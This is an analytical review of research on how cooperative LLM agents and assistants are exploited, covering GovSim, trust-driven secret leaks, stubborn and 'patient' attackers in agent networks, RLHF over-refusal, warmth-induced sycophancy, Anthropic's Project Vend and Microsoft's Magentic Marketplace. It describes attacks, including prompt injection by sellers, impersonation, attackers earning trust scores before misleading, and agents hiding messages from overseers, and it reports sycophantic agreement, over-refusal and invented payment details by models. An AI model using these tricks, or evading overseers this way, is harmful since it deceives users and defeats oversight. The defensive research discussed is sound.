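Kulshreshtha and colleagues summarise their results as perfect stability among cooperators and collapse within one to seven rounds once a member is uncooperative. But only the two GPT models were perfectly stable among cooperators, and GPT-5-mini sometimes lasted the full game even with a hostile member. Mistral-7B emptied the stock in the first round without a hostile member, so its result can't show what effect one has. Model size does not fully explain these differences. *Reproducibility Study*, which repeated the original GovSim experiments with smaller and newer open models, disputes the earlier claim that only the largest models can keep the stock from running out.

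The honest agents could have limited the damage in some of these games, but only by giving in. The cooperative GPT teams took 10 units per agent in each round, 40 in total, and the stock survived. In one of the sample plans, the greedy member takes 25 units a round. The other three could have kept the total at 40 by taking 5 each, and would have received 60 units apiece over 12 rounds. Across all six hostile behaviours, GPT-4.1-mini teams with a hostile member averaged 47.7 units per agent, including the hostile one. But giving in rewards the greedy member with 300 units. The agent that made threats demanded the same 25 units every month and said it would empty the stock if anyone resisted. Honest agents then face the same choice as the player in Press and Dyson's extortion scheme.

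A hostile member also did more damage when it planned better. Kulshreshtha and colleagues combined survival, gains, equality and restraint into a health score out of 100. In the fishing game with GPT-4.1-mini, the team scored 51.1 when the hostile agent followed a single unchecked plan and 16.1 when it used the full process of selecting and revising plans. A cooperation researcher who tested a team only against a casually selfish member would therefore have greatly overestimated its robustness.

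Human raters who knew which hostile behaviour to look for found it in 29 of 30 conversations. In the March 2026 version of the paper, Kulshreshtha and colleagues also tested defences built on language models, which detected some of the behaviours, but others remained "largely undetectable". Detection alone would not have been enough. The greedy agents had instructions to be openly selfish, and their teams were among the quickest to collapse. An honest agent that recognises greed still needs some way to restrain it, such as a limit on how much anyone can take or a vote to remove a member. Whoever designs the shared fishery for cooperation would have to write those rules.

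### What agents tell teammates they trust

A hostile member can also do harm by getting a teammate to reveal a secret. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,488 exchanges in which one agent held confidential information and another asked for help. They wrote 19 scenarios, set in a company, on a deep-sea expedition and in a colony on Mars. In a typical scenario, a chief archaeologist knows the code for a hatch, and the submersible's driver asks for it.

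Xu and colleagues set trust at three levels, labelled 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, using instructions such as "you don't trust him at all" or "you trust him very much". The agents had no history together on which to base trust. The researchers then measured the share of exchanges in which the agent disclosed more than the task needed. The figures below are for AgentScope, the software they mainly used to connect the agents.

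| Model | Low trust | Default | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

The software connecting the agents also mattered. When AutoGen replaced AgentScope, DeepSeek over-disclosed in 38% of exchanges even at low trust, and in 56% at high trust.

Xu and colleagues conclude that trust makes agents both more successful at their tasks and more likely to leak information, which they call a paradox. Their evidence supports only the claim about leaks. The success rates they report for Llama-3-8B (5%, 22% and 71%) are identical to its over-disclosure rates, and they refer readers to the over-disclosure chart for them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much useful cooperation increased with trust, which a designer would need to know to decide whether the leaks were worth it.

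Some of the disclosures were also reasonable. In one scenario, a warehouse full of gold is on fire, the manager can't move the gold alone, and an employee asks for the password so that he can help. A manager who strongly trusts this employee should probably tell him. Xu and colleagues used a strict standard under which disclosing any sensitive item could count as a leak, and they describe the result as an upper bound.

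Xu and colleagues present most of the leaks as accidents of friendly cooperation, but in at least six of the 19 scenarios the asking agent is instructed to deceive. In one, an employee falsely claims that the boss has ordered a password change. In another, a player in a role-playing game tries to get the real code as well as the fictional one. Disclosure was less common when the asking agent impersonated someone (20%) than in emergencies and other unexpected requests (41%). Xu and colleagues think that obvious signs of malice made the agents more careful, in which case an attacker would do better to invent an emergency than to impersonate someone.

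The experiment shows that a model told to trust a teammate will also guard its secrets less. People can trust a colleague's good intentions without thinking he should know every password, but these agents often failed to make that distinction. A developer who writes "trust your teammates" to help the agents work together may therefore change what they reveal, even if a security team has written separate confidentiality rules.

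Xu and colleagues tried two defences. The first divided each secret among several agents so that no single agent could give it away. This cut Llama-3-8B's rate of over-disclosure from 71% to 38% at high trust, but raised it from 5% to 15% at low trust. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise to the extra messages the agents exchanged to coordinate, some of which their strict standard counted as exposure. The second defence, a guardian agent that checked messages before they were sent, cut Llama's rate at high trust to 36%, and DeepSeek's from 50% to 40%. Xu and colleagues state that the defences did not materially reduce task success, but this is hard to accept because their success figures are the same as their leak figures.

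### Who talks to whom

A team's layout affects how far one member's influence reaches. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) studied teams that discuss a multiple-choice question over ten rounds while one member keeps arguing for a wrong answer. They used Friedkin and Johnsen's model from sociology of how people change their minds.

Suppose an agent starts with an opinion s, in the form of a probability for each possible answer. Its opinion now is b, and the average opinion of its neighbours, weighted by how much attention it pays to each, is n. In the next round its opinion becomes

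γs + (1 − γ)[αb + (1 − α)n].

The number γ measures the agent's stubbornness, which is how strongly it holds to its first opinion. The number α measures its resistance to changing its present one. If γ is one third and α is one half, the agent gives equal weight to its first opinion, its present opinion and its neighbours. In the long run, it settles halfway between its first opinion and where its neighbours end up.

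If none of the honest agents is stubborn (γ = 0), they will all eventually adopt the opinion of a single hostile member that never changes its own, wherever it sits in the team. This happens because the influence of their first opinions fades with every round, while the hostile member's opinion stays fixed. Some stubbornness prevents this, and the hostile member's influence then depends on the team's layout.

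In this example, a team of six uses the equal weights above, and one hostile member never changes its opinion. In a star, one agent, the hub, talks to all the others, and they talk only to the hub. If the hub is hostile, each of the other five ends halfway between its own first opinion and the hub's, so the hub contributes (1 + 5 × ½)/6, or 58%, of the team's average final opinion. If all six agents talk to each other and give every other member's opinion equal weight, the hostile member's share is 31%. If it is at the edge of a star, its share is 23%, because it can influence the others only through an honest hub.

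Abedini and colleagues tested this order on teams built from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-235B and Ministral-3-14B. They used questions that the honest agents answered correctly without an attacker, and measured how often the attacker switched an honest agent to a wrong answer. In teams of six, it succeeded 65% of the time from the hub of a star, 33% in a fully connected team and 24% from the edge of a star. This is the order the theory predicts, but the close match with the worked example is partly luck, because the example measures influence over an average opinion rather than the rate of changed answers. The equations also explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in how the agents' opinions moved, depending on the model.

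The safest layout therefore depends on which positions the hostile member could occupy. If it is equally likely to be any of the six agents, its average success rate in a star is 31%, about the same as in a fully connected team. If the developer can guarantee an honest hub, the rate in a star is 24%, making it the better choice. If an attacker can choose which agent to take over, it will choose the hub, and the star becomes by far the least safe layout. Many commercial systems are stars, with one agent that hands out work to the rest. A star of six agents needs only five links, compared with 15 in a fully connected team, which saves a lot of communication. This is a good reason to choose a star if all members are expected to be honest, but a designer may need to reconsider if the coordinator could be compromised.

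In the stag hunt, El Mir and colleagues also placed the hostile member in a star network. Honest members hunted stag 13% of the time when the hub was hostile and 28% when it was honest. Hunting stag always scored nothing with a hostile member in the game, and the honest members scored 2.6 points a round with the hostile hub and 2.2 with the honest one, although the paper counts the lower rate of stag hunting as greater damage. A team's rate of cooperation can therefore be a poor measure of how well its honest members are doing.

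A team can be made more resistant without changing its layout, but each method has drawbacks. Going from four agents to eight generally reduced the attacker's success, but it means running twice as many agents, and it helped least when the attacker held the hub. Prompts that made honest agents more stubborn and more persuasive also helped, except with Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model, which had trouble keeping up the assigned manner. But stubborn agents find it harder to agree, and a stubborn agent that is honestly mistaken pulls the team towards its mistake. At the extreme, agents that never listened to each other would be immune to persuasion but would gain nothing from talking. Abedini and colleagues derive the drawbacks of stubbornness from their equations, but their main experiments measure only how often attacks succeed, so it is still unclear how much useful agreement is lost for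 a given amount of stubbornness. Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2025) also tested members who argued for wrong answers in several group structures, and report that all the countermeasures they tried had some effect.

### An attacker that earns trust first

Abedini and colleagues tried to make agents give less weight to members who were often wrong, rather than make every agent harder to persuade. The system's owner gave the team ten warm-up questions with known answers and turned each agent's accuracy into a trust score. The scores appeared beside the agents' messages, and the prompt instructed all agents to treat them as the main factor in deciding whom to believe.

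This worked well against an attacker that was hostile from the start. The next test used a patient attacker, which answered the warm-up questions correctly and only then began to mislead the team. The table shows how often the attacker turned an honest agent's right answer into a wrong one.

| Model | No trust scores | Fixed scores, attacker hostile from the start | Fixed scores, patient attacker | Updated scores, patient attacker |
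|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

With GPT-OSS-120B, fixed scores made an attack that had rarely worked succeed nearly every time. The honest agents had been fairly good at resisting a bad argument, but under the defence they were instructed to defer to whoever was making it. If more than about 8% of attackers were patient, a team built on this model would have done better without the scores. A patient attacker is like a new eBay seller who builds up a good record on cheap items before cheating on an expensive one.

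Abedini and colleagues then had the owner keep checking a random fifth of the later questions and adjust the scores. This helped a lot, because the attacker couldn't tell which answers would be checked. Even so, against three of the five models, a patient attacker did better with updated scores than an attacker did with no scores. The test was deliberately harsh, since the attacker knew when the warm-up ended. But the defence needs a central owner who already knows the right answers to some of the questions. An attacker targeting only one decision could also keep its score high by answering everything correctly until then.

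This result is a bigger problem for separate design than a defence that only slows a team down. A specialist who tested the trust scores only against a constantly hostile agent would have reported a large improvement for every model. The harm came from the interaction between the scores and the agents' willingness to follow a trusted teammate, and neither looks dangerous by itself.

### Whether cooperation training adds the weakness

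If training a model to cooperate also made it easier to exploit, each success by cooperation researchers would leave more work for the people who defend against attacks. Several of these papers suggest that such training may have this effect. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues proposed it for teams of game players. El Mir and colleagues call the losses of their persistent models an "alignment tax", and Xu and colleagues blame over-disclosure partly on training that rewards a model for being helpful.

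El Mir and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the effect of training from that of the models' size or architecture. Mixtral, DeepSeek and GPT-4o are also tuned to be helpful assistants, and in the four-player games they gave up on the stag after a betrayal, or in GPT-4o's case sometimes before one. GPT-4o's behaviour also varied with the group, and in groups of five and six it gave up for good in fewer than half of its games. The split between trusting and wary models disappeared when the prompt did not mention hidden messages or the number of players, so the weakness is unlikely to be a fixed result of training.

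EIR-MAPPO is evidence on the other side, since its agents learned to cooperate and to guard against traitors at the same time. It suggests that the choice of training partners matters more than the amount of cooperation training. An agent trained only with loyal teammates has no chance to learn to recognise a disloyal one. A direct test would be to train one copy of a language model to cooperate with honest partners and another with a mixture of honest and hostile ones, then compare both copies with the original in the same games.

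Most of the models tested are old, which limits how far these results apply today. Five of the six in the stag hunt date from 2024, and GPT-4o is two generations behind OpenAI's current models. The Llama-3-8B that leaked so much also dates from 2024 and is very small. Most of the models in the work on stubborn agents are about a year behind the best ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in the stag hunt, permanently stopped hunting the stag in all 17 of its four-player games with a hostile teammate, but in only 8 of 14 games with six players.

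Newer models may instead cooperate too little. *CoopEval*, a 2026 comparison of ways to sustain cooperation, found that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas played only once, whether or not they reason at length before answering. It also cites reports that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. A stag hunt differs from a single prisoner's dilemma because a player who trusts the others has no reason to leave, so the trend may not carry over. If it does, current models would lose less to a liar than Qwen2.5 did, but would also miss more of the gains from cooperating with honest teammates.

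Developers could respond by training or prompting their models to be more cooperative. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* accepts that this can help, but argues that in an open system nobody can assume that every participant has had the same moral instruction, or that the instruction will hold up under stronger pressure to win. It proposes changing the rules of the interaction instead, so that cooperating is in each agent's own interest. Such rules give some protection against members that weren't trained to cooperate, as long as those members respond to their own payoffs. The script in the stag hunt didn't respond to its payoff, so it would have kept hunting hare under any rule that let it stay in the game.

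## Helpful assistants facing people who manipulate them

Most people who use AI deal with a single assistant, which cooperates by doing what they ask. A hostile user starts with an advantage over a hostile teammate, because the assistant is meant to serve its users.

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked to people on Twitter, and within 24 hours users had got it to post offensive messages. PCWorld reported that Microsoft's Peter Lee apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. He didn't explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had told Tay to "repeat after me", and that it had learned the phrases as well as repeating them. If so, the attackers only needed Tay to do things that would have been harmless with honest users.

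### Two sets of comparisons

Six years later, Anthropic tried to train an assistant that would help honest users and resist hostile ones. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then trained the assistant to write answers that the reward model would score highly.

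Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, paid workers asked the model for help with tasks such as writing, answering questions and planning, and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke the model, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer so that the reward model could learn to score it lower. The first round produced about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Later rounds added 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harmlessness.

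Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted sharply when a reward model was trained on data for only one of them. A model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and one trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful answer. To score below chance, a model must have learned something that favours the wrong answer. For example, a clear and thorough plan for a bank robbery is a good answer if only helpfulness counts.

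Mixing the two sets removed most of the conflict. Bai and colleagues varied the proportions in steps of 10%, keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons, and found that larger reward models did better on both aims and depended less on the exact mixture. They also gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight. This cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model, which had 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the largest, which had 52 billion. They suggest this is because larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, and can then apply a different standard to each.

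Consistent with this, the finished assistant trained only to be helpful was far easier to provoke than the one trained on both sets, which was still very helpful. Workers preferred the mixed assistant's answers to those of professional writers 56% of the time, compared with 51% for the helpful-only assistant. This is weak evidence that harmlessness training did not reduce helpfulness, because the result did not fit Bai and colleagues' other rankings and many of the questions were easy. But a large loss of helpfulness would probably have shown up.

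So Anthropic could collect the two sets of data separately, but it had to combine them in training. Even collecting them separately caused a problem.

### Refusing harmless requests

Early versions of the mixed assistant gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. This is a form of over-refusal, in which an assistant declines or sidesteps harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

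Bai and colleagues blamed the way they had collected the harmlessness data. An assistant can score well on almost any attempt to provoke it by saying it can't answer, which is much easier to learn than being useful. The workers had also picked the more harmful answer at each turn, which led the conversations further towards harm. The data therefore taught the model what to avoid but contained few good replies to people with bad intentions. Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to behave more like a hostage negotiator, explaining why a request is harmful and trying to talk the person out of it.

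Bai and colleagues asked workers for the most harmful answer, partly because this was a sensible way to study attacks. But it made the data less useful for training an assistant. Someone planning the collection for both purposes might have asked for the best answer as well as the worst.

They partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training. They also planned to have workers pick the best answer in future, although some workers in an early trial had found it confusing to provoke harm while rewarding the least harmful reply. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers instead started with a purely helpful assistant, then trained it to be harmless using an AI model's judgements in place of people's. This assistant tended to explain its objections to a harmful request rather than evade it.

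To measure over-refusal, testers can send an assistant harmless requests that look suspicious, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and count how many it declines. They also need to count how many harmful requests it refuses, because an assistant could get a perfect score on the first test by answering everything or on the second by refusing everything.

The share of real requests that are harmful matters too. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and an assistant refuses 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would refuse 95 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. As on Wikipedia, counting only the attacks stopped would leave out these mistakes.

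Bai and colleagues also tested a filter that flags requests that are unlike ordinary requests for help. Given one harmful and one harmless request, the best version rated the harmful one as more unusual about 85% of the time before seeing any harmful examples, and about 94% of the time after seeing ten. A team could build such a filter with very little knowledge of attacks, but it would also tend to flag honest people with unusual requests.

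### Training for warmth

An assistant can also give in to users who aren't asking for anything harmful. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a model to sound friendlier makes it less accurate. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies.

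The test questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the subject. The warm models made more errors, and the gap depended on what else the user wrote.

| User's message | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
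| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who felt down about everything wrote that they thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected them, while the warm model offered sympathy and agreed. The paper's summary puts the rise in errors at 10 to 30 points, but the average rise for plain questions was below 10.

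To check that the warm style was responsible for the errors, and not retraining in general, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained models on replies in a cold style that was direct and emotionally neutral. The first version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), did this with two models, and the published version added GPT-4o. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a smaller and less consistent effect than warmth training.

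The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b did worse on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A company could therefore have one team train a friendly personality and another check that the model still refused harmful requests, and neither team would notice that the model had become less truthful.

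The users in these tests were mistaken but were not trying to manipulate the assistant. Warmth also differs from helpfulness, since someone who asks about a medicine wants the right answer. But a manipulator could exploit the same weakness by pretending to be sad and stating something false. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that commercial developers may balance warmth and accuracy better than their simple training did. They suggest using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, but it is not yet known whether this would work.

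They also suggest that human raters may reward warmth over correctness. Bai and colleagues had found a related fault in their reward model, which scored a confident but inaccurate account of US presidential elections much higher than an admission of ignorance. An assistant trained with such a reward model would learn to sound knowledgeable when it should say that it doesn't know.

### A shop run by Claude

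Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in which the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small but real business for about a month in spring 2025. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, which tests AI systems. The business was a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, consisting of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. Claude's instructions were to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, almost all of them Anthropic employees, through the messaging service Slack.

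Customers persuaded Claude to hand out discount codes and reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% employee discount when 99% of its customers were employees. Claude called this an excellent point and later announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

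Employees also asked for sensitive items and for instructions for making harmful substances, and Claude refused. Its training against harm evidently covered dangerous chemicals but not selling a metal cube at half price, which harmed only the shop's owner. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests like the one for a discount.

Some of Claude's other mistakes had little to do with helpfulness. It told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. It charged $3 for a drink that employees could take free from the fridge next to the shop. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. An assistant whose only fault was eagerness to please would have ordered the drink and made about $85. The steepest loss came partly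 from customers' enthusiasm for metal cubes and partly from Claude quoting prices without finding out what the cubes cost.

Anthropic then changed several things at once. It replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, showed Claude what each item had cost, and gave it a customer database, a web browser and a way to collect payment before ordering. New instructions made Claude check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025) lists these checks among the most effective changes. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Claude quoted customers higher prices and longer delivery times, but these were more realistic.

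Adding a supervisor helped much less. A second AI agent, named Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, setting sales targets and ruling on financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash used the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses, so it was a poor check on them.

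Because the model, tools and instructions all changed during the second phase, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the better model. Part of it may have come from the customers, who got tired of asking for discounts and moved on to other tricks. One employee convinced Claude, without any evidence, that part of the organisation had voted on a name for the new chief executive. After a further suggestion, Claude announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected to the job. Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* run their own tests. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

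### Sellers who manipulate a buyer's assistant

An assistant that buys things for its user faces manipulation by sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by researchers at Microsoft, describes a simulated market in which some agents acted for customers and others for restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating, and a purchase that lacked even one of them was worth nothing. For example, a customer who valued the right meal at $20 would gain $10 by buying it for $10, but would lose $10 by paying that price for the wrong meal.

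The assistants did fairly well when sellers were honest. When the search tool gave them the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers.

The researchers then put manipulative text in some businesses' descriptions. Some descriptions claimed fake awards or quoted invented reviews, while others warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Two versions used prompt injection, and the stronger one imitated an emergency alert and claimed that competitors were closed or under FBI investigation.

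Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it, though the fake emergency had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative business, and fake awards and reviews also increased its sales.

All the models had another weakness, which a seller could exploit without lying. They accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Even Sonnet 4.5, the hardest to manipulate, took the first offer every time in some tests. A restaurant could therefore gain more by replying quickly than by improving its food or lowering its prices.

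Longer lists of search results also led to worse choices. Going from three results to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Nobody in the experiment tried to exploit this, but a seller with many Sybil identities could presumably do so by filling the list with its own offers.

### Eagerness to please and lack of ability

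Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every manipulative seller in Microsoft's market, but it ran Anthropic's shop for part of the phase in which employees could still trick the shopkeeper. One likely reason for the difference is that the sellers' manipulative text was fixed in advance, while employees had months to find out what worked.

A more important difference may be whom the assistant was serving. In the market, resisting the seller was part of helping the customer. In the shop, customers asked for favours, and Claude was supposed to please them while protecting the owner's money. Training an assistant to help whoever is talking to it is therefore more of a problem when that person's interests conflict with those of the business it represents.

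One way to tell the two kinds of weakness apart is to check whether the assistant still fails when nobody is pressing it for anything. If it does, as Claude did when it invented a payment account, the cause is probably a lack of ability. If it fails only when someone asks for a favour or insists, the cause is more likely eagerness to please.

Andon Labs' later shop had problems of the first kind. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, the AI manager of a store in San Francisco, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy on this but forgotten it, and needed a reminder. In September 2026, Slashdot described the store as having no customers and losing money fast, so its losses did not depend on manipulative customers.

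The distinction isn't always clear, because an agent also needs to be able to notice a trick. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions from the office shop in January at a price fixed in advance. Claude and Cash were ready to agree until another employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. A tougher negotiator who didn't know the law might have agreed too.

A direct test would compare versions of the same model with and without helpfulness training, using the same tools and the same customers. Anthropic did not run this test, so its explanation for the discounts remains a suspicion. Bai and colleagues came closer with two assistants that differed mainly in their training data. The one trained only for helpfulness was much easier to provoke, which shows that training matters as well as ability.

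Newer models improved, but not evenly. GPT-4.1 resisted sales tricks that worked on GPT-4o. The second version of the shopkeeper was much better at serving honest customers than the first, but employees could still talk it into absurd decisions. The models in the shop and the market are now more than a year old, so these results are better evidence of the kinds of weakness assistants can have than of how serious those weaknesses are today.

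### Whether better training can remove the conflict

Doing whatever the user asks will always conflict with avoiding harm, because some users ask for help with bank robberies. But few developers want that kind of obedience, and much of the conflict researchers have measured came from crude training. Bai and colleagues' assistant became overcautious because its data had too few examples of good replies to hostile people. Ibrahim and colleagues' models learned from replies rewritten for their tone, with no reward for correcting a user's mistake. Developers can improve both kinds of data, but only if the people working on helpfulness and the people working on attacks plan the training together.

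Better training can't give an assistant information it has no way to obtain. Suppose a customer tells a shop's AI assistant that a $3 drink was missing from an order. An honest customer and a cheat could send the same message, and the assistant would have to treat them alike. If a refund costs $3 and refusing an honest customer loses $12 in future business, giving refunds is better as long as fewer than three-quarters of such claims are false. But if customers learn that the shop always pays, more of them may make false claims.

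As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the right amount of generosity depends on how many people will abuse it. But changing the shop's procedures can sometimes remove the need to judge this. Once customers had to pay before Claude ordered a tungsten cube, Claude no longer had to guess whether they would pay later.

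## When separate work can be combined safely

Requiring payment upfront protected Anthropic's shop no matter how Claude treated its customers. The people who built the payment page didn't need to know how easily Claude gave in to customers, and the people who trained Claude didn't need to know how card payments work. Programmers often divide work this way. The most familiar example is the encryption behind web addresses that begin with "https".

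### What TLS promises

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is a protocol that sets up a protected connection between two programs on the Internet. It is designed to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and message forgery (Rescorla, 2026, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*). A shop's programmers give TLS the name of a server and the data to send. TLS checks the server's certificate, agrees on new keys with the server and encrypts the data.

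The shop's programmers don't have to read the 137-page standard. They can send the same orders and receipts as they would if nobody were tapping the line. Cryptographers can also improve TLS without redesigning the shop. When version 1.3 changed how the two sides agree on keys, most applications needed only an updated library. TLS therefore does very well on the separability test, because the best design for the shop is the same with or without eavesdroppers, and honest customers lose little beyond a brief delay when the connection opens.

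TLS doesn't guarantee that the server's owner is honest. A shop with a valid certificate can take a customer's money and send nothing. In the bicycle sale, TLS would deliver the buyer's false limit of $210 to the seller's assistant intact. The guarantee TLS does provide also depends on certificates going to the right people. Once the attacker who diverted Softaculous's traffic in August 2026 had a certificate, TLS would protect a customer's connection to the attacker.

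### Proofs that survive combination

Many components that are secure on their own can't be reused as freely as TLS. Canetti's *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols* gives the example of a sealed-bid auction. Each bidder publishes a commitment, a number that hides the bid but prevents the bidder from changing it. After all the commitments are in, everyone reveals their bids.

In one well-known method, everybody knows two numbers, g and h. To commit to a bid of x, a bidder picks a random number r and publishes c = gˣ · hʳ, using a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work backwards to the exponents. A rival who sees c can publish c · g, which equals gˣ⁺¹ · hʳ. When the honest bidder reveals x and r, the rival reveals x + 1 and r. If bids are in dollars, the rival wins by one dollar, although she didn't know the honest bid when she committed to hers.

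The method hid the honest bid and held both bidders to their commitments, as promised, so a specialist who tested it in isolation would have approved it. But the auction also required that nobody could base a commitment on someone else's, and a designer can't easily list every such requirement in advance.

Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, proposed a standard that doesn't need a list:

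1. The designer describes an ideal service, in which a trusted party privately collects everyone's inputs, does the job and hands out the results.
2. An imaginary tester, called the environment, stands for everything else in the system, including users and other protocols. It chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and can exchange information with the attacker at any time.
3. The protocol passes if, for every attack on it, there is an attack on the ideal service that no environment can tell apart from the first.

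Canetti proved that a protocol that passes the test can replace the ideal service in a larger system without giving attackers new opportunities, even if many other protocols are running at the same time. The larger system's designers can then reason as if they had the trusted party. The commitment method fails the test because it gives the rival something to copy, whereas a trusted party would keep the honest bid to itself.

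Earlier definitions let the environment communicate with the attacker only before and after the protocol ran. They therefore did not cover attacks that use information from one protocol against another while both are running, as the rival does in the auction.

Known protocols for encryption, signatures and secure connections meet Canetti's standard. Two people who don't trust each other can't make a commitment that meets it through messages alone, without help such as a trusted registry of keys or a group of helpers with an honest majority. Components that share a secret key also need a stronger version of the theorem. Someone has to provide a trusted starting point before the rest of the work can be divided, as with Friedman and Resnick's register of names.

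The theorem also doesn't show that the designer chose the right ideal service. For example, a perfectly secure auction will still sell at a low price if the bidders have secretly agreed not to compete.

### Safe agents in an unsafe system

The claim by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system is compatible with Canetti's theorem, although the two seem to conflict. Suppose a company has one AI agent that can read salary records but can't contact outsiders, and another that can email anyone but can't read the records. Tested separately, neither can leak salaries. If the company then lets the first agent ask the second to send messages, a prompt injection in a file may be enough to leak them.

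So the claim is correct if "safe" means that an agent can't do harm alone. Each agent passed because it lacked an ability the other had. The company could instead label every salary with the people who may see it, and require every agent to keep the label attached and obey it. It could test each agent against that rule separately, and two agents that always followed the rule could not leak a labelled salary by passing it between them. Canetti's theorem works for a similar reason, because it requires a guarantee that holds whatever surrounds the component.

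Labels are less useful against agents that want to evade them. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that agents can hide messages in ordinary conversation so well that an overseer who reads every word can't detect them. For example, an agent could encode a salary in its choice of adjectives, and the label would be lost. The company would then have to limit what each agent knows, which also limits how much the agents can help each other.

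### CaMeL's separation of plans from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits what untrusted text can cause an AI agent to do. It builds on a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one language model can act and another reads the untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Julie a summary of all job applicants:

1. A planning model, which sees the request but none of the applicants' data, writes a short program to fetch the records, summarise them and send the result to Julie.
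2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The planning model never sees the records it fetches.
3. A second model, called the quarantined model, writes the summary. It has no tools, so all it can do is return text.
4. The interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each action it can check a security policy, such as a ban on emailing private data to outsiders.

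If an applicant hides an instruction to email the records to a stranger, the planning model never reads it, and the program has no step that would carry it out.

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that agents completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%), while SecureClaw completed 59. The SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL to its own test software, which may partly explain CaMeL's lower completion rate.

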